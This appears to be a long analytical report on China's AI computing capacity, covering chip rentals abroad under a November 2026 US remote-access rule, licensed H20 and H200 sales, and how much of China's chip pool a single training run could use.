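The 2027 forecast of 2.8 million H100e looks possible but ambitious even without the new rule, based on a rough check of the electricity needed. Another 1.8 million H100e would need 2 gigawatts at the 2025 efficiency of OpenAI's data centres, or 1.1 gigawatts if efficiency keeps improving at its recent rate. That is half to nearly all of the capacity under contract in Johor. Without the rule, Chinese customers could have found that much across several countries, but only by taking a large part of the region's new data centres.

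### Whether rented chips belong in the ungoverned pool

Before November 2026, Chinese companies could use most rented chips without a licence or any American monitoring, which is enough to count those chips in the ungoverned pool. The argument for leaving them out is that the United States could end this access at any time. The owner of a data centre in Malaysia, for example, depends on American companies for new chips and has assets that American sanctions can reach. If the US government tells the owner to stop serving a Chinese customer, the owner can do so within hours.

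Whether to count rented chips also depends on what the total is for. They clearly belong in an estimate of what Chinese developers could train in 2026, because a customer who has already downloaded a model keeps it even if access to the chips is later cut off. It makes more sense to exclude them when estimating what China could do in 2030 against determined American opposition.

The table gives both totals, based on the Institute for Progress forecast. The frozen-rentals row assumes that Chinese companies keep the capacity they have but cannot add to it.

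| China's computing power (H100e) | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| With rentals on the earlier trend | 4.6 million | 8.8 million | 1.9 |
| With rentals frozen at 1 million | 4.6 million | 7.0 million | 1.5 |
| With rentals lost during 2027 | 4.6 million | 6.0 million | 1.3 |
| Without rentals in either year | 3.6 million | 6.0 million | 1.7 |

Losing all rented capacity would cut China's expected total for the end of 2027 by about a third, from 8.8 million to 6.0 million. That is a fairly small loss compared with the growth of frontier training compute, which at fourfold a year increases by the same ratio in a little over three months. The loss would probably hurt training more than that suggests, because rented chips include some of the newest that Chinese companies can use, and many of those companies use them mainly for training.

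Even without rentals, the total includes many chips whose supply depends on American policy. The Russian technology site ServerNews (2026) reports that about 65 percent of the 8.8 million H100e forecast would come from US-designed chips. If all the rented chips are American designs, such designs would still provide about 2.9 million H100e inside China, nearly half of the remaining 6.0 million. These include smuggled chips and licensed ones, whose supply the US government is also trying to reduce.

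### What the rule requires

The November rule still controls chips rather than computing services. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre in any foreign country will use the chips to provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, directly or through an intermediary. The Bureau of Industry and Security will consider applications case by case, so the rule does not ban rentals outright.

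Access counts as significant above about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster explains that this threshold can apply to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites that share resources and balance work between them as a single system. An operator can't avoid it by splitting a large cluster between two connected buildings.

The limit is far below what frontier training needs. At 40 percent utilisation, 760 H100s running for nine months would perform about 7×10^24 operations, a seventieth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. They could still train a useful model, since in about five months they could supply the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3.

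A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. The rule treats companies from other countries under a US arms embargo the same way. A Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance would count, even if it signed the contract and paid the bills itself. A start-up that moved its headquarters to Singapore and had no Chinese parent might not, although sellers must also check for indirect Chinese ownership or control.

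The rule also covers chips that operators already own. A data centre that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence once it begins providing significant computing power to Chinese ones. Operators that were already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and those that continue without one after that "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for operators that want to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but weaker for those content with the chips they have.

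The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows its users. The bureau considers them less of a security threat. They are also a large part of the business of companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, so the exemption could protect considerable rented capacity. But the same kinds of chips can often train a language model, and an operator that doesn't inspect its customers' work may find it hard to tell the two uses apart.

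American companies are exempt from the separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil only if the exporter reports the shipment. The exemption does not cover the rule on remote access. Oracle could therefore send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a country licence, but it would apparently still need a licence to rent them to Tencent on a large scale.

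The Commerce Secretary can add more countries to the list after consulting other officials. The bureau also says it may punish governments that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions or tighter chip controls. These powers are partly meant to stop the trade from moving to another country. They could also make foreign governments less willing to help.

Some of this may change, because the rule is interim and companies can submit comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on several points, including the threshold and the definition of linked data centres.

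### Early effects

Suppliers began to pull back before the deadline for existing contracts. Besides Nvidia's reported instruction to stop server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order, according to Nanos and colleagues. Some operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips. DAMAC, an Emirati company that has reportedly supplied Nvidia computing power to Alibaba, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect, 정 reports.

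Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on an earnings call that everyone in China would have less advanced computing power, regardless of when they had started leasing or building abroad. He expected the rule to affect training schedules for Tencent's next models, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Alibaba said that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad, but that it was still assessing the consequences. Nvidia said at about the same time that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, so Chinese companies could not easily replace rented chips with licensed ones.

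Smaller developers may be more exposed. 정, citing Reuters, reports that Z.ai was having trouble developing GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November. Moonshot expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to more than a year if it lost access to computing power abroad. If each model needs the same amount of training, that would mean Moonshot gets at least half of its training capacity from abroad.

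These statements are useful evidence, but they don't show how much capacity Chinese companies have lost. Existing rentals could legally continue until February, so a delay in November must have come from suppliers acting early, the loss of planned expansions, or problems unrelated to the rule. A company whose model is late also has a reason to blame Washington. Tencent's warning is more credible because listed companies usually prefer to reassure investors.

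Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) gives a larger estimate, comparing the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies. Strict enforcement, along with a crackdown on smuggling and an end to H200 licences, would raise the American lead in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. Removing only the rentals in the Institute for Progress forecast would raise a sixfold lead to just under ninefold, roughly half of that increase. This share is approximate because it combines two organisations' figures.

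### What Chinese companies may still be able to use

The most obvious way around the rule is to rent many small clusters, each below the limit. Replacing 1 million H100e this way would take more than 1,300 separate data centres, because the limit applies to all of a site's Chinese customers together. One large training run across those sites would require connecting them, and they might then count as linked. Small rentals could still be useful for experiments and serving users.

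Hidden customers are a bigger problem. A Chinese developer can rent through a local company that appears independent, and the exporter may be several contracts away from the chips' user. The rule requires sellers and data centres to investigate ownership, but a determined customer can make it hard to trace. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued in May that the effectiveness of cloud controls would depend on their scope, whether governments could enforce them technically, and how clearly they defined the services covered.

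Large training runs should be easier to detect than small ones. A cluster of 100,000 chips uses a great deal of electricity, and few companies can afford to rent one. An operator that broke the rule would also risk its supply of new chips for one tenant. The rule will therefore probably reduce the largest rentals considerably, while many smaller ones survive.

Enforcement also depends on whether the American government stays committed to it. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Bureau of Industry and Security. The department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its trade blacklist only on 23 November, after the affair had become public. The bureau must also enforce a rule that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote, according to its *BIS Issues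 Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Washington could also allow more rentals under its own supervision. In Rhodium's other scenario, President Trump makes a deal with China that steers Chinese developers to large American cloud companies. They would get more computing power, but the United States would know where it was and could withdraw it. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is between this and strict enforcement, partly because the administration worries about Chinese retaliation.

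Data centres inside the United States are the largest remaining legal gap. The rule applies when someone exports chips or transfers them within a foreign country, so it doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still build a data centre there and use it from abroad. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, had warned in June that American cloud infrastructure could be supplying computing power that China lacked, and that the US government had too little oversight of it.

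Chinese companies would take a considerable risk by relying on this gap for a large project. American authorities have more power over a data center in Texas than over one in Johor, and Congress is considering a bill that could close the gap. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that giving someone remote access to a controlled chip could count as exporting it. The bureau could then regulate the service directly, without waiting for a shipment or a change in how an operator uses its chips.

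The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, Caijing reports, but by early December it had not passed the Senate, where an earlier version had also stalled. The bill has support from both parties, while industry groups and some foreign governments object to giving the United States such broad authority over an international service. Until the bill becomes law, a Chinese company that can find an American provider willing to rent to it may have an easier legal route to Nvidia's newest chips in the United States than in Malaysia.

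## What licensed sales of the H20 and H200 add

Nvidia can also sell chips to China with the US government's permission. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved exports of about 880,000 advanced chips, with roughly as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from Huawei in all of 2026. By November only about 40,000 of them had reached mainland China, mainly because the Chinese government kept the rest out.

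### Two chips with different strengths

The H20 and H200, like the H100, belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 export controls, so it cut the chip's arithmetic speed but kept its memory fast.

| | H20 | H200 | H200 ÷ H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic (TFLOP/s) | 148 | 989 | 6.7 |
| 8-bit arithmetic (TFLOP/s) | 296 | 1,979 | 6.7 |
| Memory (GB) | 96 | 141 | 1.5 |
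| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) describes the H200 as almost six times as powerful as the H20. The ratio of their rated speeds is slightly higher.

Training depends mostly on arithmetic speed. The earlier example of a 100-day, 5×10^26 FLOP run would require 146,000 H200s or about 975,000 H20s. Connecting that many H20s would require far more networking equipment, and utilisation would probably fall.

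The H20 can come much closer to the H200 when running a model. A model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8-bit form takes up 70 GB, which fits on either chip. To write one token for one user, the chip has to read all 70 GB from memory. An H20 can do this 57 times a second and an H200 69 times, so the H20 is 83 percent as fast despite having 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed.

The H20 loses some of this advantage when it serves many people at once. A chip can read each parameter once and use it for several users, doing about two operations for each user. In the time it takes to read a one-byte parameter, an H20 can do 74 operations, enough for 37 users, and an H200 can do 412, enough for 206. Beyond 37 users, arithmetic speed limits the H20, while the H200 can keep adding users up to 206 without slowing down. In practice, both chips also have to read each user's conversation from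 memory, which makes bandwidth matter more and helps the H20.

The 1.5 million H20s that ChinaTalk counts in China have the arithmetic speed of about 224,000 H200s but the memory bandwidth of 1.25 million. They add a great deal to China's ability to serve a frontier model but little to its ability to train one, while H200s add to both.

The H200 is also cheap enough to compete with newer chips. IFP estimates that it gives about 70 percent as much 8-bit arithmetic per dollar as the B300, and about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. A Chinese laboratory could build a training cluster as powerful as an American one for about 50 percent more money. If developers learned to train in 4-bit arithmetic, which Hopper chips like the H200 don't support, the H200 would offer only 20 percent as much training performance per dollar as the B300. In December 2025, IFP found no evidence that anyone was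 training large models that way.

### Licensing from 2025 to January 2026

The US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, but in August the Trump administration announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if the government received 15 percent of the proceeds. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia then estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if geopolitical problems went away. It sold about $50 million because large orders never came, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November earnings call. Chinese regulators had banned H20 imports in the meantime, apparently to promote domestic chips.

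In November 2025 President Trump decided not to let Nvidia sell China a version of its newer Blackwell chips. A month later he said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 if the United States received 25 percent of the sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule on these sales on 13 January 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The rule took effect two days later and covers the H200 and comparable AMD chips.

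The rule did not guarantee a licence. The bureau would consider each application separately, and only for chips already on sale in the United States, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026) quotes other conditions. Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, the buyer had to screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The testing requirement brought chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan into the United States, where the government could collect its 25 percent as a tariff.

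The sales also had a volume cap, which Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* describes as half the amount sold in the United States.

These conditions depend heavily on what applicants disclose. Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Its chairman, Brian Mast, said that Nvidia's applications named two suspected smuggling fronts, Maginfra and New Matrix. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) cites a New York Times report that both had empty offices and ties to companies under national security sanctions. It is unclear whether the bureau approved sales to either company.

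### How many chips the United States approved

Licensing records that the House committee released on 19 November 2026 show that the US approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to China from December 2025 through May 2026. News reports that month also gave a total of 272,000, which comes from the same records but covers only Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026) takes this smaller total from Bloomberg. The company figures in Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) add up to the same number: 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD.

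The four companies therefore account for 31 percent of the approvals. The Pentagon lists all four as Chinese military companies, although it added some only after their licences had cleared. Chris McGuire, the former US official behind the Council on Foreign Relations forecast, called it "astonishing" that such companies had received over 30 percent of the AI chips sent to China. His figure matches their share of approvals, but the records do not show how many chips each company received.

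Companies had asked for 3.4 million chips, and the government approved about one in four. Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they requested, while Alibaba got 75,000 of the 950,000 it wanted. The Decoder's earlier *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips* gave a limit of 75,000 per buyer for about ten companies, or about 750,000 chips in all, which is reasonably close to the official total. Tencent's larger figure includes its subsidiaries.

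If every approved chip were an H200, the licences would cover 880,000 H100e. AMD's MI325X is about a third faster than the H200, so the true figure is somewhat higher, by an amount that depends on AMD's share.

### Beijing's limits and the stockpile in Hong Kong

The records listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped" on 11 May. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Beijing was blocking purchases to protect its own chip industry. In July another Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

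Beijing then relaxed its position slightly. In July, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prefer Chinese processors for running models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. The technology publication The Information reported these details, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

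ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the weeks before 19 August, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the United States allowed each company to buy up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

Most of the chips went to Hong Kong, which cannot supply enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Running them all as efficiently as OpenAI's data centres ran in 2025 would take about 670 megawatts, more than a quarter of the capacity under contract in Johor.

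On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The announcement came a day after the bureau issued its rule on remote access and less than a week after Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the H200 policy, resigned as chief executive.

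Depending on which stage they refer to, reports of "H200 sales to China" can differ by a factor of more than 80.

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Companies asked to export | 3.4 million |
| The US government approved | 880,000 |
| In storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Reached the mainland under licence | about 40,000 |
| Installed and running | unknown, probably under 40,000 |

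The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. A year earlier, an eight-chip H200 server cost about 2 million yuan in China, or $37,500 per chip including the rest of the server. If Nvidia received $25,000 to $37,500 per chip, it sold 64,000 to 96,000 chips that quarter. In the previous quarter, H200 sales to China were 1 percent of data centre revenue, or less than $1 billion. Sales over the two quarters therefore total at most about 135,000 chips.

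Selling 600,000 chips at those prices would have brought in at least $15 billion. Nvidia or its distributors may still own most of the stockpile, so Nvidia might not have recorded the sales yet. Or the 600,000 figure, which comes from two anonymous sources, may be much too high.

If Chinese companies have already bought these chips, Beijing could probably let the chips into the mainland without a further decision by Nvidia or Washington. That would add a third to the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counts inside China. If Nvidia still owns the chips, its halt may keep them out, and it could sell them elsewhere.

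### What unlimited exports would have done

IFP published its analysis just before Trump approved H200 sales. It compared the AI computing power that the United States and China would each gain from chips made in 2026, so its ratios leave out the chips each country already had.

| H200 exports to China | US lead in 8-bit arithmetic | US lead if 4-bit arithmetic is useful |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no smuggling | 21 times | 49 times |
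| No limit on quantity | 1.3 to 4.0 times | 2.1 to 6.7 times |

The lowest ratio is 1.2 in IFP's summary and 1.3 in its main text. The ranges are wide because IFP modelled nine scenarios with different levels of Chinese demand, including government subsidies of up to $15 billion. In some scenarios Nvidia's suppliers cannot expand, so each chip made for China leaves fewer for other buyers. Hopper and Blackwell chips use much of the same memory, factory capacity and packaging, which is also why the January rule protects American supply.

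If American supply stays the same, China would have to import just over four times as many H100e as it makes to cut the American lead from 21 times to 4 times. Demand on that scale looks realistic, because the 3.4 million chips in the licence applications are almost four times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output. However, some companies may have asked for more than they expected to get.

The next table applies the same reasoning to the 2026 numbers. It starts from IFP's figure of a 21-fold lead and assumes that China makes 880,000 H100e of its own.

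| H200s added to Chinese output | US lead |
|---|---|
| 40,000 (reached the mainland) | 20 times |
| 640,000 (including the Hong Kong stockpile) | 12 times |
| 880,000 (approved) | 10.5 times |
| 3.4 million (requested) | 4.3 times |

Licensed sales have barely changed the American lead so far, but the approvals could have halved it. IFP expected China to make much less than 880,000 H100e, in which case each imported chip would have mattered more.

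### A forecast for 2026 and what happened

In early 2026, Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire computing power equal to about 320,000 B300s that year, with a 90 percent range of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected legally imported H200s to provide about 60 percent and Huawei chips about 25 percent. The rest would come from smuggled chips and from Ascends that foreign factories had made illegally. The comparison below of the forecast with the results counts each B300 as 2.5 H100e.

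| Source | Forecast (H100e) | Estimates for 2026 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 480,000 | 40,000 on the mainland |
| Huawei chips | 200,000 | 880,000 |
| Smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad | 120,000 | 350,000 to 1.4 million, smuggled chips only |
| Total | 800,000 | 1.3 to 2.3 million |

Grunewald overestimated H200 imports twelvefold and underestimated Huawei more than fourfold. The errors partly cancel, so the low end of the outcome falls within the forecast's range. The high end is well above the forecast's maximum of 1.5 million H100e.

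The H200 forecast was a reasonable prediction of American policy. If the stockpile in Hong Kong really holds 600,000 chips, Nvidia exported more than Grunewald expected, and whether China has "acquired" them depends on how that word is defined. Grunewald did not foresee that Beijing would be willing to leave so many useful chips in warehouses.

On Huawei, Grunewald correctly identified memory as the limit, but Huawei got further than expected with slower memory and its leftover foreign stock.

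### Whether sales slow Huawei

Nvidia has long argued that American companies should not abandon the Chinese market. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding it would be "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Some officials agree. On this view, cutting off sales would give Huawei a protected market, whereas Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips will keep writing software for them, leaving Huawei with less revenue and fewer users to help it find and fix problems.

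IFP replies that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand because it lacks memory and manufacturing capacity. If Huawei sells every chip it makes, imported H200s add to China's total computing power without taking sales from Huawei. IFP also expected the Chinese government to guarantee demand for Chinese chips whatever the US did.

Prices in 2026 support IFP's view. By the end of October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times as much as a year earlier, as you would expect if buyers wanted far more computing power than they could get. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that export controls allow, worth over $35 billion at list price. Even if each card provided only a tenth of the computing power of an H100, together they would provide 300,000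 H100e, more than seven times as much as the licensed H200s that reached the mainland.

Huawei's growth is less informative. Its shipments rose by nearly 60 percent in 2025, even after China had bought well over a million H20s, and by 86 percent in the first half of 2026, when almost no licensed chips were arriving. Output seems to have followed the supply of dies and memory more closely than it followed American sales, though someone who favours sales could attribute the 2026 rise to the lack of competition.

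Beijing's behaviour is better evidence for Nvidia's side. China gave up hundreds of thousands of H200s during a severe shortage, apparently because officials think imports harm domestic chipmakers, at least in the long run. Tencent also expected the November restrictions to help China's chip industry, according to a ServerNews headline.

China's behaviour also weakens Nvidia's argument that sales would make China dependent on US chips. Sales can do that only if the Chinese government allows them, and it blocked the H20 and most of the H200s once Washington was willing to sell them. IFP was right that Beijing would protect demand for domestic chips, but wrong to expect it to allow H200 imports because China had no chip as good.

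Beijing's distinction between training and running models suggests where each argument applies. Chinese chips are good enough for much of the work of running models for users, so imports could eventually replace them there. They are much worse for training, and DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Ascends shows why a lab would want H200s even if Huawei had chips to spare. A lab that trains on H200s also has less reason to help Huawei improve its software, which could slow Huawei in a way that production figures would not show for years.

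For 2026 and 2027, the evidence favours IFP, since the shortage is so large that licensed chips would mostly add to China's computing power. Nvidia's argument could strengthen late in the decade if Chinese memory production grows enough that Huawei's sales are limited by demand rather than by the supply of parts.

### A single sale or a share of American sales

How much licensed chips help China in the long run depends on whether the sales continue and grow. Suppose China's stock of AI computing power is 20 units and would grow 1.5-fold a year without licensed chips. In one case, the United States approves a single sale of 10 units in the first year. In the other, it lets China buy a fixed share of what American customers buy, so China's purchases start at 10 units and grow 2.5-fold a year, as world sales of AI computing power have recently.

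| | No licensed sales | One sale | Fixed share of US sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at the start | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| After one year | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| After two years | 45 | 55 | 80 |
| After three years | 68 | 78 | 165 |
| After four years | 101 | 111 | 355 |
| Growth factor in the fourth year | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

The single sale increases China's stock by a third in the first year but by a tenth after four years. It slightly lowers the later growth factors, because the same additions are a smaller fraction of a larger stock. The fixed share makes the stock grow faster every year and more than triples it by the end.

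The January rule may work more like the first kind of policy, although it looks like the second. Nvidia's worldwide revenue from all Hopper chips had fallen to about $2 billion in the quarter ending in October 2025, as American customers moved to Blackwell. At $25,000 a chip, that is about 80,000 chips a quarter. If the cap were half of current American purchases of the H200, it would allow at most 40,000 chips a quarter and keep shrinking. The bureau could hardly have approved 880,000 chips in six months under such a cap, even if a large share of them were AMD's.

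The approvals make more sense if the cap counts everything American customers have bought since the H200 went on sale in 2024. But those purchases are nearly complete, so once China had used up that allowance, it would get little more. For licensed sales to raise China's growth rate year after year, Washington would have to keep approving newer chips. Nvidia now releases a new generation about once a year, and Trump has so far refused to let China buy anything from the Blackwell generation or later.

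Even a large, permanent share would not let China's stock keep pace for long with fourfold growth in frontier training compute. To keep up, the share would have to rise every year, as with smuggling, and Beijing would have to allow the imports.

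## How much of the pool one training run could use

If the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counts inside China formed a single cluster, that cluster could repeat Grok 4's training run in about eight days at 40 percent utilisation. No Chinese developer has a cluster anywhere near that size. The chips belong to competing companies, many are serving users, and they come in several designs that don't work well together. Many are Ascends, which do less useful work in training than their rated speed suggests. The usable share is the fraction of the pool that one training run could use after these deductions.

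### The largest clusters

The biggest Chinese cluster with a published estimate appears to be in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, on a campus run by the data centre company VNET. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that it holds 123,000 H100e of Huawei 910C chips, possibly for ByteDance. The table compares it with two other Chinese sites, based on Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Alibaba Zhangbei*, and with the two largest known American sites. IT power is the electrical capacity of the computing hardware alone, without cooling.

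| Site | H100e | IT power (MW) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1,019,000 | 824 | 1,240 |
| VNET, Ulanqab | 123,000 | 221 | 560 |
| Huawei, Horinger | 81,000 | 170 | 480 |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | 32,000 | 169 | 190 |

Colossus 2 has 12 times as much computing power as the Ulanqab campus. These estimates come partly from satellite images of cooling equipment, and Epoch AI reports that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Even if Epoch AI had overestimated Colossus 2 and underestimated Ulanqab by that much, Colossus 2 would still have about six times as much computing power. Epoch AI is more likely to have missed a large Chinese site altogether. According to its *AI data centers*, its directory covers about 44 percent of the world's AI computing power.

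Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, growing about 3.3-fold a year. Ulanqab reached its present size in December 2025 and should grow about 1.9-fold a year to reach 388,000 H100e by September 2027. Meta's Hyperion should be nearly ten times that size four months later. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, put Horinger at about 7 percent of Colossus 2. That matches the 104,000 H100e Epoch AI expects at Horinger in late December 2026, when another building should open. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

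Chinese builders advertise much larger sites. Global Times' *World's largest single AI computing facility enters operation in China's Ulanqab* (2026) describes a campus from the energy company Envision with 2 gigawatts of planned capacity and room for a million processors. The number of chips installed could be far lower. A million Ascend 950s would be two-thirds of the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

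Even a single site may not work as one cluster, since Epoch AI counts buildings within about 10 km of each other as one site whether or not a network connects them. Individual companies can also have few chips. According to Cunningham, in a leaked transcript from July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equivalent to 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. This allocation is about 10,000 H100e, or 0.6 percent of the computing power inside China, though DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips.

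Until the November 2026 rule, a Chinese company could get a larger cluster by renting one. If Tencent's lease of 100,000 chips from Oracle consisted entirely of Nvidia B300s, it would provide twice as much computing power as the Ulanqab campus.

### Chips that serve users

DeepSeek is planning a much larger Huawei cluster, but mainly to run its models. TechNode (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, describes a plan for at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, or about 80,000 H100e, in a data centre that DeepSeek is building in Inner Mongolia. The order equals half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and the schedule depends on how fast Huawei can make them. In September, DeepSeek had no plans to use them for training.

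Two months later, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cited a Chinese newspaper report that DeepSeek would train its next major model on Ascend chips. The newspaper report and the earlier one both rely on anonymous sources. Both could be right if DeepSeek trains V5 at another site, or DeepSeek may have changed its plans.

China's AI industry as a whole also uses most of its chips for running models. Nick Corvino of ChinaTalk estimates that training accounts for only 23 percent of the industry's demand for computing power. In a ChinaTalk scenario, the work of serving users grows fivefold in a year, in line with worldwide growth in the amount of text AI models process. If the training cluster stays the same size, its share falls to less than 6 percent. Corvino kept training constant only because he was unsure whether it would grow or shrink,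 but the scenario shows how popular products can take chips away from training.

A company can move chips from serving users to training if it accepts worse service or less revenue. However, the Ascend 950PR and the H20 are poorly suited to training.

The final training run also has to share computing power with the research behind it. Cunningham estimates that the run may use a fifth or less of the computing power that goes into developing a model, because a laboratory must first test designs and data on smaller models. A company could pause those experiments for a few months, but that would delay its next model.

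### Chips that do not combine

Training splits one calculation across thousands of chips, which must finish each step at nearly the same time. A cluster with fast and slow chips runs at the speed of the slow ones unless engineers divide the work carefully. Chips from different companies also use different software, networks and number formats. Cunningham finds little public evidence that anyone has trained a single model across several Chinese brands of chip, although platforms such as SenseTime's SenseCore can assign separate jobs to different chips.

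By ChinaTalk's count, Huawei's 910B and 910C are the largest chip family, with 39 percent of the computing power inside China. The H20s provide 12 percent and the H800s 6 percent. Together, the H800s could still complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about four months, but Chinese companies bought them separately and already use them in many data centres.

The remaining chips can still run experiments, generate training data and serve users, which frees the best uniform cluster for the main training run. A country that assigned its chips this way would therefore lose less to incompatibility between brands than the number of brands suggests.

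### Training on Ascend chips

DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Ascends is the best-known evidence against using them for large runs. Several later attempts have been more successful. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reported that 1,000 910Cs handled post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Pre-training, the earlier stage, usually takes much more computing power. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, called the work a leap forward but noted that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

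The Chinese delivery company Meituan provides stronger evidence. It says it trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. LongCat-2.0 uses only about 48 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 35 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers together and then by six gives 1.0×10^25 FLOP, a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4.

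Meituan did not name the chip, but it disclosed that each one had less memory than an H800, which rules out the 910C and the 950 and suggests the 910B or a similar chip. A 910B has one of the 910C's two processor dies, so 50,000 910Bs would provide about 19,000 H100e. Cunningham estimates that the run took 33 days. If the same cluster had continued at that rate for nine months, it would have done about 8×10^25 FLOP, a sixth of Grok 4's training compute.

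Meituan says the team finished the run without returning to an earlier saved version. That suggests Chinese engineers can now keep a very large domestic cluster working, which DeepSeek could not do with R2. But nobody outside Meituan can confirm the claim, and the company has not disclosed how long the run took or what utilisation it achieved.

Cunningham assumes 30 percent utilisation, the figure Huawei reported for training its Pangu Ultra model on about 6,000 Ascends. He also assumes that a cluster makes progress only 40 to 75 percent of the time because of failures, restarts and delays. Together, these assumptions give 12 to 23 percent of rated speed. The 40 percent used for Nvidia chips elsewhere in these calculations may not allow for every interruption, so comparing it directly with this range would be a little unfair to Huawei.

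Comparing the two companies' chips avoids that problem. Nvidia's GB300 has about five times the rated speed of the Ascend 950DT, but in Cunningham's model it does eight to ten times as much training work. The Ascend's utilisation, the share of its rated speed it achieves, is therefore 50 to 63 percent of Nvidia's, or 20 to 25 percent if Nvidia's is 40 percent. These are modelled results, since nobody has published a side-by-side test of a large training run.

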